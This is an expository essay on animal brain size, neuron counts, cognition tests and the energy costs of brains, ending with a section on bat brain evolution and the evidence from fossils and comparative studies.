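A brain's mass includes blood vessels, supporting cells and fibres, and neurons vary greatly in size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method for counting neurons that turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers count the nuclei in small samples, use a stain to identify those from neurons, and then estimate the total number of neurons in the tissue.

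Herculano-Houzel and colleagues applied the method to the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kg, about three times as much as a human brain, and contained 257 billion neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement.

| | African elephant | Human |
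|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Neurons per milligram of cortical grey matter | 3,661 | 21,450 |

The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, had twice the mass of a human one but only a third as many neurons. If its grey matter had been as dense with neurons as a human's, it would have held about 31 billion, nearly twice the human number. Mice have far more densely packed neurons than either, with up to about 122,000 per milligram.

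The researchers conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex may explain why humans have greater cognitive abilities than elephants. This is plausible, and it avoids a problem with EQ, which gives the African elephant a score of only 1.3, similar to that of a camel or a squirrel. But the evidence is limited, because the study tested no behaviour. The team had earlier proposed that cognitive ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant would rank well above humans. A simple count also gives every neuron equal weight, although those in the elephant's cortex are on average 10 to 40 times as large as in other mammals, and a neuron with many more branches may well do more.

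Birds show even more clearly how misleading brain mass can be. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Large parrots and members of the crow family have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

A second difficulty is that a brain can grow because one region has grown, and the animal need not become any better at tasks that rely on the others. The elephant is again an example. Its cerebellum has 45 neurons for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals examined. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. If so, one feature of the elephant's way of life accounts for most of the neurons in its brain. *The functional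 adaptations of mammalian brain structures through a behavioural ecology lens* (Bertrand and Krubitzer, 2025) describes this as a general pattern, in which mammals acquired specialised senses and brain structures as they moved into new niches.

### Do larger brains go with better results?

In 2007, Deaner and colleagues compared several measures of brain size with how well species of non-human primates had done in laboratory tests of cognition. The size of the whole brain was the best predictor of performance, and EQ did worse. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* illustrates EQ's failure with capuchin monkeys, which have a higher EQ than gorillas but less cognitive ability.

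The reason may be that EQ corrects too strongly for body size. A larger body needs some extra brain to run it, but probably less than the formula assumes. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the amount by comparing males and females of primate species in which the sexes differ greatly in size. If the two sexes are equally intelligent, the male's extra brain should be roughly what his extra body requires. This gives an exponent of about 0.27, instead of the 0.77 used in the EQ formula.

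The choice between these exponents changes the ranking. A capuchin weighs about 3 kg and has a brain of about 70 g. A gorilla weighs about 100 kg and has a brain of about 470 g, which is less than 7 times as large. With an exponent of 0.77, the gorilla would need a brain 15 times as large as the capuchin's to rank equally, so the capuchin ranks well above it. With an exponent of 0.27, the gorilla would need a brain only 2.6 times as large, so it ranks well above the capuchin. The second ranking fits the test results better.

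Ignoring body size altogether does not work either. Deaner said in an account by Grand Valley State University, where he taught, that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake" but that some correction is probably necessary. Without one, it would be hard to explain why men have larger brains than women on average but no consistent advantage in IQ, and whales and elephants would have to be more intelligent than people. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* similarly argues that if two species have equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity to spare.

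In the largest direct comparison of species, from 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two short tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social group was a poor one.

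Most of the species were mammals, however, and many were primates. When other researchers gave the cylinder task to more birds, the pattern only partly held. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these members of the crow family did about as well as chimpanzees and other great apes, with brains a small fraction of the size. Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that larger brains still went with better results among the birds. Brain size may therefore be a useful guide among similar animals but not between distantly related ones, as one would expect if birds have more neurons per gram of brain. The trend among birds also has exceptions, since *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird did very well.

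The tasks may not be good measures of self-control. Parrots did poorly at going round a cylinder, yet they can wait a long time for a better reward, which seems to demand more self-control. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task is a bad measure for them. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that neither of MacLean's tasks involves choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, which is what self-control usually means.

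*Self-control has a social role in primates* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) reanalysed results from five tasks given to the same primate species to check whether the tasks measure the same thing. Researchers had described all five as tests of inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulse. The tasks fell into two groups. One contained MacLean's task with the moved food and a task that involved waiting for a larger reward, and the other contained three tasks that involved barriers or cups. A species could therefore look good or bad at inhibition depending on the test. The reanalysis used few species and did not account for their relatedness, so the exact grouping is uncertain.

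Among carnivores, species with larger brains relative to body size were more successful at opening a puzzle box. No single brain measure has so far predicted performance in every group of animals tested.

### One general ability or many fitted ones?

Ranking species on a single scale of intelligence makes sense only if they differ in some general ability. Burkart and colleagues are more inclined than Shuker and colleagues to think that animals have such an ability.

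The evidence comes mostly from test batteries, in which researchers give the same individuals several tasks and look for a single factor like the human *g*. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews experiments with mice in which such a factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation on five learning tasks. Most bird species gave similar results, but song sparrows' scores formed two factors. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives a range of 30–60% of the variation for animals in general.

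These figures sound impressive beside the 40% or so that is typical of humans, but they depend heavily on how many tests the animals took. In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation r. The main factor that the most common method extracts from k tests then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Number of tests | Unrelated tests (r = 0) | r = 0.185 | r = 0.33 |
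|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 40% |

Even when three tests are uncorrelated, the main factor accounts for a third of the variation. So a figure of 40% is evidence of a real connection between tests if there are ten of them, but very little evidence if there are only three. The mouse results, from five tests, correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.25.

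In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tests in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). So animals that do well on one test tend to do slightly better on others, but at that average, an animal's score on one test explains only about 3% of the variation in another. The researchers call this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

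The true correlation could be stronger, because animals' test scores are noisy. An animal may be distracted, frightened or not hungry on the day. If scores on each test correlated at only 0.5 when the same animals repeated it, noise would halve the correlation between different tests, and an average of 0.185 would correspond to a real correlation of 0.37 between the abilities. The review of pigeon research suggests that unreliable scores may be why song sparrows did not show a single factor.

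Conversely, an animal that is bold or very hungry may do better on every task without being more intelligent. Tasks that look different may also rely on the same simple process. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* found a single factor in pheasants' performance on tasks that all involved learning which colour led to food. This is evidence of a consistent ability to learn associations, which is much narrower than general intelligence. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that humans may be more likely to solve problems by finding a rule, so a factor of the same size in people and pheasants may have different causes.

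Differences among individuals are also distinct from differences among species. A general factor found among pheasants shows that some pheasants do better than others on several tasks, perhaps because they grew up healthier. It does not show that pheasants as a species have a general ability, or that evolution could raise all of their skills together. Researchers sometimes write *g* for the factor within a species and *G* for a similar factor across species.

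*A Modular Mind?* addresses both levels by reanalysing the results of individual apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks, which covered inhibition, memory and two kinds of physical reasoning. Species and kind of task each accounted for about 17% of the variation, while differences between individuals accounted for very little. Some species therefore did better overall, as one would expect from a general ability, but the kind of task mattered just as much. The researchers concluded that primate minds are at least partly made of separate skills, which evolved under different pressures in different species.

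## The energy a brain needs and how animals pay for it

According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011), the brain uses 2–10% of the body's energy in vertebrates other than humans, and this demand stays high whatever the animal is doing. Nearly 80% of a neuron's energy goes into signalling to other neurons, which continues while the animal rests. Another 13% maintains the electrical charge across the cell membrane, which a neuron needs even when it isn't signalling. A leg muscle, by contrast, uses little energy when the animal sits still. An animal therefore has to fuel its brain even in the months when food is scarcest.

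The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy when an animal is young. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain uses 87% of resting energy in newborn humans and 44% at the age of five. Much of a mammal's brain growth happens before weaning, when the body is still small. Young animals also need energy to grow quickly past the size at which they are most vulnerable, so the brain and the rest of the body compete for the same food.

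### What a neuron uses

Herculano-Houzel took published measurements of brain glucose use in six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human) and divided them by the number of neurons in each brain. The brains differed more than 3,600-fold in mass and 1,200-fold in number of neurons, but glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40%. A billion neurons need roughly 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain with 86 billion needs about 516. On these figures, the human brain uses so much energy simply because it has so many neurons.

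The figure of 6 kcal is an average for brains in which about 80% of the neurons are in the cerebellum. A neuron in the cortex uses nearly twenty times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. The average would therefore greatly overestimate the energy needs of an elephant's brain, which has 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum.

A brain's energy use grows faster with size than a whole body's does. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power of 0.86, while the usual exponent for the whole body is about 0.75. A brain 100 times as large therefore needs about 52 times as much energy, while a body 100 times as large needs about 32 times as much. The increase may be even steeper in primates, whose neurons do not become sparser as their brains get larger. Herculano-Houzel's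 figures imply that a primate brain 100 times as large needs about 100 times the energy.

### How long an ape would have to eat

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, used the cost per neuron to estimate how many hours a day a primate must spend eating raw food. For a body of M kilograms and a brain with N neurons, the daily need in kcal is:

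need = 70M^0.75 + 0.000000006N

The first term is a standard formula for the energy an animal uses at rest, and the second is the 6 kcal per billion neurons. They estimated that a primate takes in 25.352M^0.526 kcal per hour of feeding. Dividing the energy it needs by this figure gives the number of hours it must feed.

| | Gorilla | Human eating like an ape |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 124.7 kg | 65 kg |
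| Neurons | 33.4 billion | 86 billion |
| Daily energy for the body | 2,612 kcal | 1,602 kcal |
| Daily energy for the brain | 200 kcal | 516 kcal |
| Intake per hour of feeding | 321 kcal | 228 kcal |
| Hours of feeding needed | 8.8 | 9.3 |

The human brain accounts for about two and a quarter of those 9.3 hours, while a gorilla's brain requires only 37 minutes of feeding. Gorillas feed for almost 8 hours a day on average and sometimes for as long as 10. Orangutans, which also feed for about 8 hours, lose weight when food is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that apes cannot sustain much more than 8 hours of feeding a day, and that human ancestors could support their larger brains only with a richer diet, which they attribute to cooking.

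The formulas also imply a trade-off between body size and number of neurons. Energy needs rise faster with body mass than energy intake does, so beyond a certain size, additional body mass uses more energy than it helps the animal take in. A primate that feeds for 8 hours a day could support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighed about 24 kg. With 10 hours of feeding, the maximum is 113 billion neurons, at a body mass of 64 kg.

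These limits depend on a weak estimate of how fast primates take in energy. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated intake rather than measuring it. They divided the energy each of 11 species needs at rest by the hours it spends feeding, which assumes that every species eats exactly what it needs. The method therefore cannot distinguish an animal that stops eating because it is full from one that has run out of time. The resulting line also fits the gorilla poorly. At the 7.8 hours a day that they used for gorillas, it gives about 2,500 kcal, too little to support a gorilla's body even without a brain.

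Small changes in diet also make a large difference. The human in the table could manage with 8 hours of feeding if each hour provided 265 kcal instead of 228, only 16% more. Most of an ape's food goes to the rest of its body, so a modest surplus is large compared with what the brain needs.

Karin Isler, who studies the evolution of brain size, made a similar objection in National Geographic's *Q*. Females of the other great apes are smaller than women, so she thinks the argument rests mainly on the gorilla. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to yield the same energy, and this alone might explain why their brains are no larger.

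Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, redid the calculation without tying intake to body mass and raised the body's energy needs by nearly half to allow for physical activity. At 500 kcal per hour of foraging, the human in the table needs to forage for about 5.7 hours a day. They consider this rate realistic for early humans who ate seeds and meat and used tools, and note that some modern hunter-gatherers obtain 430 to 1,000 kcal an hour. But modern hunter-gatherers also cook, so these figures do not show what raw food alone would provide.

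The two models' predictions differ most clearly for a gorilla that loses weight. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a gorilla weighing 100 kg instead of 110 kg could support about 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same daily intake. In the earlier model, a smaller gorilla also takes in less food per hour, so with 8.8 hours of feeding the same weight loss would support only about 6 billion more neurons. The strength of the trade-off between body size and number of neurons therefore depends on whether intake is set mainly by an animal's size or by what it eats and how well it finds food.

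### Saving energy on the gut

If an animal cannot eat more, it might use less energy elsewhere. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that human ancestors used less energy on digestion, an idea known as the expensive tissue hypothesis. Despite their large brains, humans do not use unusually large amounts of energy at rest for their weight. Their gut, which like the brain uses a lot of energy, is smaller than expected for a primate of their size. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that better food let human ancestors manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain.

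Mammals in general do not show this pattern. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared the organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They measured body size without fat, because a fat animal would otherwise seem to have both a small brain and a small gut. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, hearts, livers or kidneys. They tended to carry less fat, perhaps because a large brain and a store of fat are alternative ways of surviving a food shortage.

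Some fish do fit the hypothesis. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) found that among Lake Tanganyika's cichlids, species with bigger brains have smaller guts. Guppies bred for large brains also ended up with smaller guts.

The evidence from living people is inconclusive. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 70 women of South Asian ancestry to test whether those with larger brains had less muscle and smaller organs. The estimated effect was in the predicted direction (−0.41), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so there may be no effect. The study also left out the gut, which is hard to scan because it moves. Even a clear result would not show how the human brain evolved, because differences between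 people partly reflect how well they ate as children.

A smaller gut is therefore one way to save energy for the brain, but apparently not the usual one in mammals. It may still have contributed in humans, because a change in a single lineage may not show up in a comparison of 100 species.

### A faster metabolism

Large-brained animals might instead use more energy overall. Isler and van Schaik (2006) found in *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution* that mammals with a larger brain for their size tend to have a higher basal metabolic rate. However, Martin and Isler point out that this rate varies only about 4-fold among mammals of the same body mass, while brain mass varies about 25-fold. If every mammal gave its brain the same share of its resting energy, and brain tissue always used energy at the same rate, brain mass could vary only about 4-fold too. Something else must account for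 the remaining variation in brain mass, a factor of about six.

Primates have larger brains on average than other mammals of the same size, but their metabolic rates are no higher. They give a larger share of their energy to the brain, and metabolic rate alone cannot explain how they do so.

### Mothers, fewer young and slower growth

According to Isler and van Schaik's expensive brain hypothesis, the brain's constant demand for energy limits its size, and a species can evolve a larger brain only by taking in more energy or by spending less on something else. An animal can save energy on its gut, growth or reproduction. Offspring with large brains may grow more slowly, which keeps them small and vulnerable for longer, or their parents may have fewer offspring and give each one more food. Species with large brains often have small clutches.

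A mother supplies the energy for much of her offspring's brain growth, first through the placenta and then through milk. Under Robert Martin's maternal energy hypothesis, an adult's brain size should therefore depend more on its mother's metabolic rate than on its own, and also on how long pregnancy and suckling last. This could explain why brain size varies so much more than metabolic rate. Two mothers with the same metabolic rate can support brains of very different sizes if one is pregnant for twice as long.

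If Martin is right, the link between an adult's brain size and its own metabolic rate is indirect, and arises because animals resemble their mothers. Martin and Isler report that larger datasets confirm a connection between brain size and both metabolic rate and length of pregnancy. But these correlations cannot show that the mother's energy is the cause, because body size, lifespan and growth rate all tend to change together. *The significance of the subplate* concludes that no single hypothesis holds across all mammals, but that Martin's is well supported for apes and humans.

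### Newborns and body temperature across the vertebrates

Song and colleagues extended the question to all vertebrates. They expected large brains to evolve where parents put a lot of energy into each offspring and where the body stays warm.

Parents with a fixed amount of energy can produce many small young or a few large ones. If the young are ten times as large, there will be about a tenth as many, so on average each must be more than ten times as likely to survive for more of them to survive in total. Song and colleagues reasoned that parents who protect or nourish their eggs can meet this condition more easily. They sorted species by whether parents abandon their eggs, guard them, carry them or nourish the embryos, and counted a bird's incubation as nourishment. Species that gave more care tended to have larger newborns in amphibians and in both main groups of fish, the ray-finned fishes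 (which include most familiar species) and the cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), but not in reptiles.

They then tested 2,580 species to see whether those with larger newborns have larger adult brains, after allowing for adult body size and how closely the species are related. The table gives the effect of newborn mass on brain mass in each class, in standard deviations.

| Class | Effect of newborn mass on brain mass | 95% interval |
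|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Mammals | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Cartilaginous fishes | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Lampreys | 0.16 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| Reptiles | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Amphibians | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
| Ray-finned fishes | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.07 |

The effect is clear only in birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes. All the mammals in the sample nourish their embryos, as do 99% of the birds and 48% of the cartilaginous fishes. All the lampreys and 75% of the amphibians abandon their eggs. Within the cold-blooded classes, brain size was related to newborn size among reptiles and amphibians that guard their eggs and among ray-finned fishes that carry them, but not among species that abandon them.

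Hagfishes and coelacanths have remarkably large young but small brains, so large newborns are not enough for a species to have a large brain. Song and colleagues attribute this to temperature. When an animal's body cools, its brain's energy use falls much less than the rest of its body's, so the brain takes a growing share. Brains also work less well when they are cold. Among the 1,059 species with temperature data, those with warmer bodies tended to have larger brains. Gillooly and McCoy had already reported such a pattern in *Brain size varies with temperature in vertebrates* (2014).

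Large newborns and warm bodies strengthen each other's effect on brain size. In a combined analysis, for a species of average body temperature, an increase of one standard deviation in newborn mass went with 0.23 standard deviations more brain mass. The interaction was 0.11, so the effect rises to about 0.34 in a species one standard deviation warmer than average and falls to about 0.12 in one equally far below it. Birds and mammals have both large newborns and warm bodies, which would explain why their brains are so much larger than those of other vertebrates.

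Warm bodies use more energy, so Song and colleagues examined whether metabolic rate, rather than temperature itself, affects brain size. They studied 177 bird and 240 mammal species with path analysis, which compares different assumptions about which traits affect which. Basal metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size in either group, whereas body temperature and newborn size did. This is compatible with the correlation that Isler and van Schaik found, because a high metabolic rate can accompany a large brain without making it possible. Song and colleagues could not repeat the test in cold-blooded animals because they lacked the data.

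The study also leaves out the food that parents provide after birth or hatching, although birds that feed their chicks have larger brains than birds that do not. For fish, the researchers used water temperature in place of body temperature, but some sharks' bodies can be up to 20 °C warmer than the water. Path analysis can rule out some causal explanations, but it cannot show that large newborns came before large brains. Humans have unusually large newborns but are no warmer than other primates, so temperature cannot explain why human brains are larger than those of other apes.

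### Mice, mountain rodents and ants

Selection experiments can show how changing one trait affects others. Biologists in Poland bred mice for high or low basal metabolic rate until the two lines differed by 50%. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the high-metabolism mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys than the low-metabolism mice, but not larger brains.

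They nevertheless learned faster. In an automated cage, mice poked their noses into openings to reach water bottles. When the researchers put sugar water in one bottle, the high-metabolism mice learned to choose it sooner, although they were no more active and drank no more than the other mice. When a bottle contained bitter quinine, only the high-metabolism mice learned to avoid it. The connections between their neurons also strengthened more after stimulation, a change that probably underlies memory.

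Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, looked for the reason in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The high-metabolism mice had a hippocampus no larger than that of mice bred at random, but its neurons were more densely packed and it contained more of an enzyme that indicates energy use. One region also had more of the tiny outgrowths through which neurons connect. Better learning can therefore require more energy without a larger brain, and comparisons of brain size would not reveal the difference.

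The evidence is statistically weak because there was only one high line and one low line, plus four lines bred at random. Chance could have changed a whole line, so the researchers treated each line, not each mouse, as one independent case. Counted this way, the result for neuron density was only borderline (p = 0.05). Neuron density also did not differ clearly between the high and low lines, so it cannot fully explain why one learned better than the other.

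Rodents on high mountains face the opposite situation, because the cold increases their energy needs while the thin air supplies less oxygen. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, compared North American deer mice from 4,350 metres and 430 metres. The highland mice had smaller braincases for their skull length. Their young still had smaller braincases when raised in a laboratory at sea level, so the difference is largely inherited.

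African laminate-toothed rats showed a similar difference, although highland and lowland animals overlapped. A third group of rodents showed no clear difference, but the researchers had only 11 skulls. A shortage of oxygen and energy is a plausible reason for the smaller brains, but predators and habitats also change with altitude. Birds at high altitudes also tend to have relatively larger brains, not smaller ones.

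The amount of energy that brain tissue uses can evolve. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, measured the metabolism of whole brains from workers of 11 species. The brain accounted for 38% of resting metabolism in the species with the smallest workers, but only 6% in those with the largest. Species that evolved more recently used less energy per gram of brain. This is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's finding that energy use per neuron is nearly constant, because Perl and colleagues did not count neurons and a gram of brain may contain fewer of them in some species. But if lower energy use per gram did not make the ants' brains less capable, evolution had reduced the energy needed for the same abilities.

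### A price more than a fixed cap

Energy limits brain size, but the limit is not fixed. Several lineages have evolved ways to support larger brains, mainly by investing more in each offspring and keeping the body warm. In the model of costs and benefits, these changes lower c, the fitness lost per unit of ability, and so raise the evolved optimum.

The limit can still be hard for a particular species to escape. Most amphibians cannot warm themselves in the sun because their skin would dry out, and most of the amphibians Song and colleagues studied abandon their eggs. Larger eggs alone would do little to help a cold animal evolve a larger brain, so a frog might have to change in several ways at once before the benefits of a larger brain outweighed the energy it used.

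Animals also do not evolve larger brains just because they have enough energy to sustain them. Song and colleagues think that warm bodies originally evolved for other purposes, perhaps sustained flight in birds and activity at night in mammals, and only later made it possible to fuel large brains. Many warm-blooded animals that feed their young still have small brains for their size. In some of them, this may be because a larger brain would be of little use in their way of life.

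## Brain size in bats

Bats are the only mammals capable of powered flight, which uses a lot of energy, and more of it the heavier the animal is. A bat therefore needs energy to carry its brain as well as to run it. By the formula for placental mammals, a 10 g bat should have a brain of about 0.27 g, so a brain a fifth larger would add only about 0.5% to its body weight. But the bat carries that weight on every flight, and the extra tissue also uses energy while the bat is roosting.

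Bats also face difficult tasks. Most echolocate, using the echoes of their calls to find their way and often their food. A bat hunting among branches has to distinguish an insect's echo from those of the leaves while steering around twigs. If the demands of flight favour small brains and difficult tasks favour large ones, bats that live in different ways should have brains of different sizes.

Biologists recognise more than 1,200 bat species, which between them eat insects, fruit, nectar, small vertebrates and blood. In *Foraging Ecology Predicts Learning Performance in Insectivorous Bats*, Clarin, Ruczyński and colleagues (2013) point out that closely related bats often live in very different ways, while distant relatives in similar habitats have evolved similar wings and calls. This makes it easier to separate the effects of a way of life from those of ancestry.

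### Fast flyers and agile flyers

Safi, Seid and Dechmann (2005), in *Bigger is not always better*, argued that natural selection should shrink brains whenever their disadvantages outweigh their benefits. They compared 104 species of bats, using wing shape to indicate how each species flies. Bats that hunt in the open tend to have small, narrow wings, which suit fast flight, while those that hunt among vegetation tend to have large, broad wings, which let them turn tightly.

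Safi and colleagues used living species to estimate the relative brain size of their ancestors. According to Zimmer, in *Look up in the sky flying hobbits*, the common ancestor's estimated brain size was about average for a living bat. Since then, brains appeared to have shrunk in the fast flyers and grown in the agile ones, especially among bats that eat insects. Safi and colleagues concluded that shrinkage matters as much as growth in the evolution of brains. They suspected that the desire to explain large human brains leads biologists to assume growth.

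It is less clear why the two kinds of flyer differ. Zimmer describes broad-winged, agile flight as using more energy. If so, the energy needed for flight would predict smaller brains in agile bats, and their brains must be larger because processing is more useful among obstacles. McGuire and Ratcliffe (2010), in *Light enough to travel*, instead describe fast flight in the open as the demanding style and think its energy needs keep brains small. It is hard to decide between these explanations by comparing living species, because wings, habitat and hunting method all vary together.

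### Did bat brains actually shrink?

Martin and Isler reject the claim that brains shrank in many bat lineages. Safi and colleagues had found no overall trend in brain size, using a statistical test of whether species further from the root of the family tree have larger or smaller brains. The test cannot work if branch lengths represent time, because all living species are then equally far from the root. Safi and colleagues had given every branch a length of 1, so a species' distance from the root depended only on how often its lineage had split. Martin and Isler object that the test therefore compared the brain sizes of bats from species-rich and species-poor groups, which does not show how brain size changed over time.

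The estimate of the ancestor's relative brain size is also weak, because it is a kind of weighted average of the values for living species. Suppose four living bats have relative brain sizes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The method puts their ancestor at about 1.0, so relative brain size seems to have shrunk in two lineages and grown in the other two. If the ancestor's real value was 0.7, it grew in all four. In Safi and colleagues' reconstruction, about half the species appeared to have smaller brains than their ancestors.

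Martin and Isler mention a case in which fossils exposed this kind of error. Living species in the branch of the carnivores that includes dogs, bears, seals and weasels suggest that their common ancestor weighed 10–50 kg, but an analysis that added 367 fossil species put the ancestor's weight at only 1–5 kg.

These objections don't affect the main comparison, because fast flyers have smaller brains than agile flyers whatever their common ancestor was like. But it matters whether the fast flyers' brains shrank over time, because shrinkage would be good evidence that a larger brain had become a net disadvantage. If their brains only grew less than those of other bats, the fast flyers may have lacked suitable mutations.

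Fossils can show how bat brain size changed, although bat skulls are fragile and rarely keep their shape. In *Evolutionary change in the brain size of bats*, Yao, Brown and colleagues (2012) used X-rays to reconstruct the space inside six fossil skulls, three from a species that lived about 35 million years ago and three from a related species about 20 million years old. They estimated body mass from the size of a molar, using a formula based on 43 living insect-eating species. The fossil bats had smaller brains for their size than the average living bat, and the team's reconstruction of ancestral brain sizes showed a general increase in this lineage.

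Maugoust and Orliac (2021), in *Endocranial Cast Anatomy of the Extinct Hipposiderid Bats Palaeophyllophora and Hipposideros (Pseudorhinolophus)*, came to a different conclusion. They studied one skull from each of four extinct species in the Old World leaf-nosed bat family, including two species that Yao and colleagues had studied. They found no increase in the family's encephalization quotient (EQ) since the Eocene epoch, which ended about 34 million years ago. Other mammals' EQs generally rose during that time, so leaf-nosed bats went from near the middle of the mammalian range to its lower part.

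The studies may disagree partly because they compared the fossils with different groups of living bats. Yao and colleagues compared them with the average living bat, whereas Maugoust and Orliac also compared them with living members of the same family, whose EQs are low even for bats. An extinct leaf-nosed bat could therefore have a lower EQ than the average living bat but about the same EQ as its living relatives. This difference in comparison would not explain why Yao and colleagues' reconstruction showed an increase within the lineage.

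Errors in body mass could also matter. Both teams estimated it from teeth, but they used different molars. In the EQ formula that Maugoust and Orliac preferred, expected brain mass rises with body mass to the power of 0.74. If they overestimated an animal's body mass by 20%, its EQ would come out about 13% too low. Maugoust and Orliac warn about such errors and about generalising from one family to all bats. With so few skulls, they could easily have missed a modest change.

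Even the oldest of these skulls is too recent to show what the first bats' brains were like. Hand, Maugoust and colleagues (2023) describe a much older, uncrushed skull from about 50 million years ago. Its inner ear suggests that modern echolocation evolved before the living groups of bats separated. Cosmos' *50 million year old fossil bat skull answer to long debated evolutionary question* reports that Hand's colleagues were already studying the animal's brain. A reliable estimate of the brain's size would test much more directly whether early bats had average-sized brains by today's standards.

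### Fast change, then slow change

Venditti and colleagues estimated how fast relative brain size changed in different mammals. The rate was high on the branch leading to bats, but within bats it has been only about 40% of the background rate for mammals. They suggest that flight may constrain the evolution of bats' brains. Maugoust and Orliac similarly suggest that flight and echolocation limited how much the brain could vary.

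A high rate of change in relative brain size does not show that brains grew, because relative brain size also changes when bodies shrink, as they may have done when the ancestors of bats evolved flight. A low rate shows that relative brain size has been fairly steady, but not that something specifically prevented it from rising. It could be steady because both larger and smaller brains were worse for most bats.

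The analysis found no overall trend in bat brain size, but it would miss a slow, modest increase that was the same in every lineage, because it relies on differences between lineages that changed a lot and lineages that changed little.

The link with flight is plausible but hard to test within mammals. All living bats inherited flight from a common ancestor, so anything else they inherited from it could also explain the slow rate of change. Some groups of bats changed faster than others although all bats fly, and Venditti and colleagues found no obvious feature that the faster groups share.

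### Metabolism, pregnancy and sperm

If energy limits brain size in bats, species with more energy available might be expected to have larger brains. In *Affording larger brains*, Jones and MacLarnon (2004) used data on 313 bat species to test three explanations of how mammals support large brains: a faster metabolism, savings on other organs such as the gut, and a greater supply of energy from the mother. They found little or no support for any of them. However, body mass and the length of pregnancy together accounted for 95.9% of the variation in brain mass.

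Body mass probably accounts for most of that figure. In McGuire and Ratcliffe's sample of 64 species, body mass alone explained 93% of the variation in brain volume. The length of pregnancy can still help explain why bats of the same body size have brains of different sizes, which is the question here. But the correlation does not show that longer pregnancies made larger brains possible, since a larger brain may take longer to grow.

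Martin and Isler see the result as more favourable to the idea that mothers' energy limits brain size, because a longer pregnancy gives a mother more time to supply energy. They suggest that the expected link with metabolic rate may be missing because some bats combine hibernation with very unusual patterns of reproduction. The evidence on guts is less ambiguous. Bats with larger brains tend to have larger guts, whereas a trade-off between the two organs would give them smaller ones. Diet could explain this, because fruit-eaters have larger brains than insect-eaters and generally have larger guts.

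Diet may also explain an apparent link between brain size and metabolism. In *The difficulty with correlations*, McNab and Köhler (2017) found that among 48 bat species, those with larger brains for their size had somewhat higher basal metabolic rates. Relative brain size accounted for only 12% of the variation in metabolic rate, and the link disappeared when they controlled for both body mass and diet.

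These results count against a simple link between brain size and the energy a bat uses at rest. They do not rule out competition for energy between the brain and flight, because basal metabolic rate excludes the energy used in flight.

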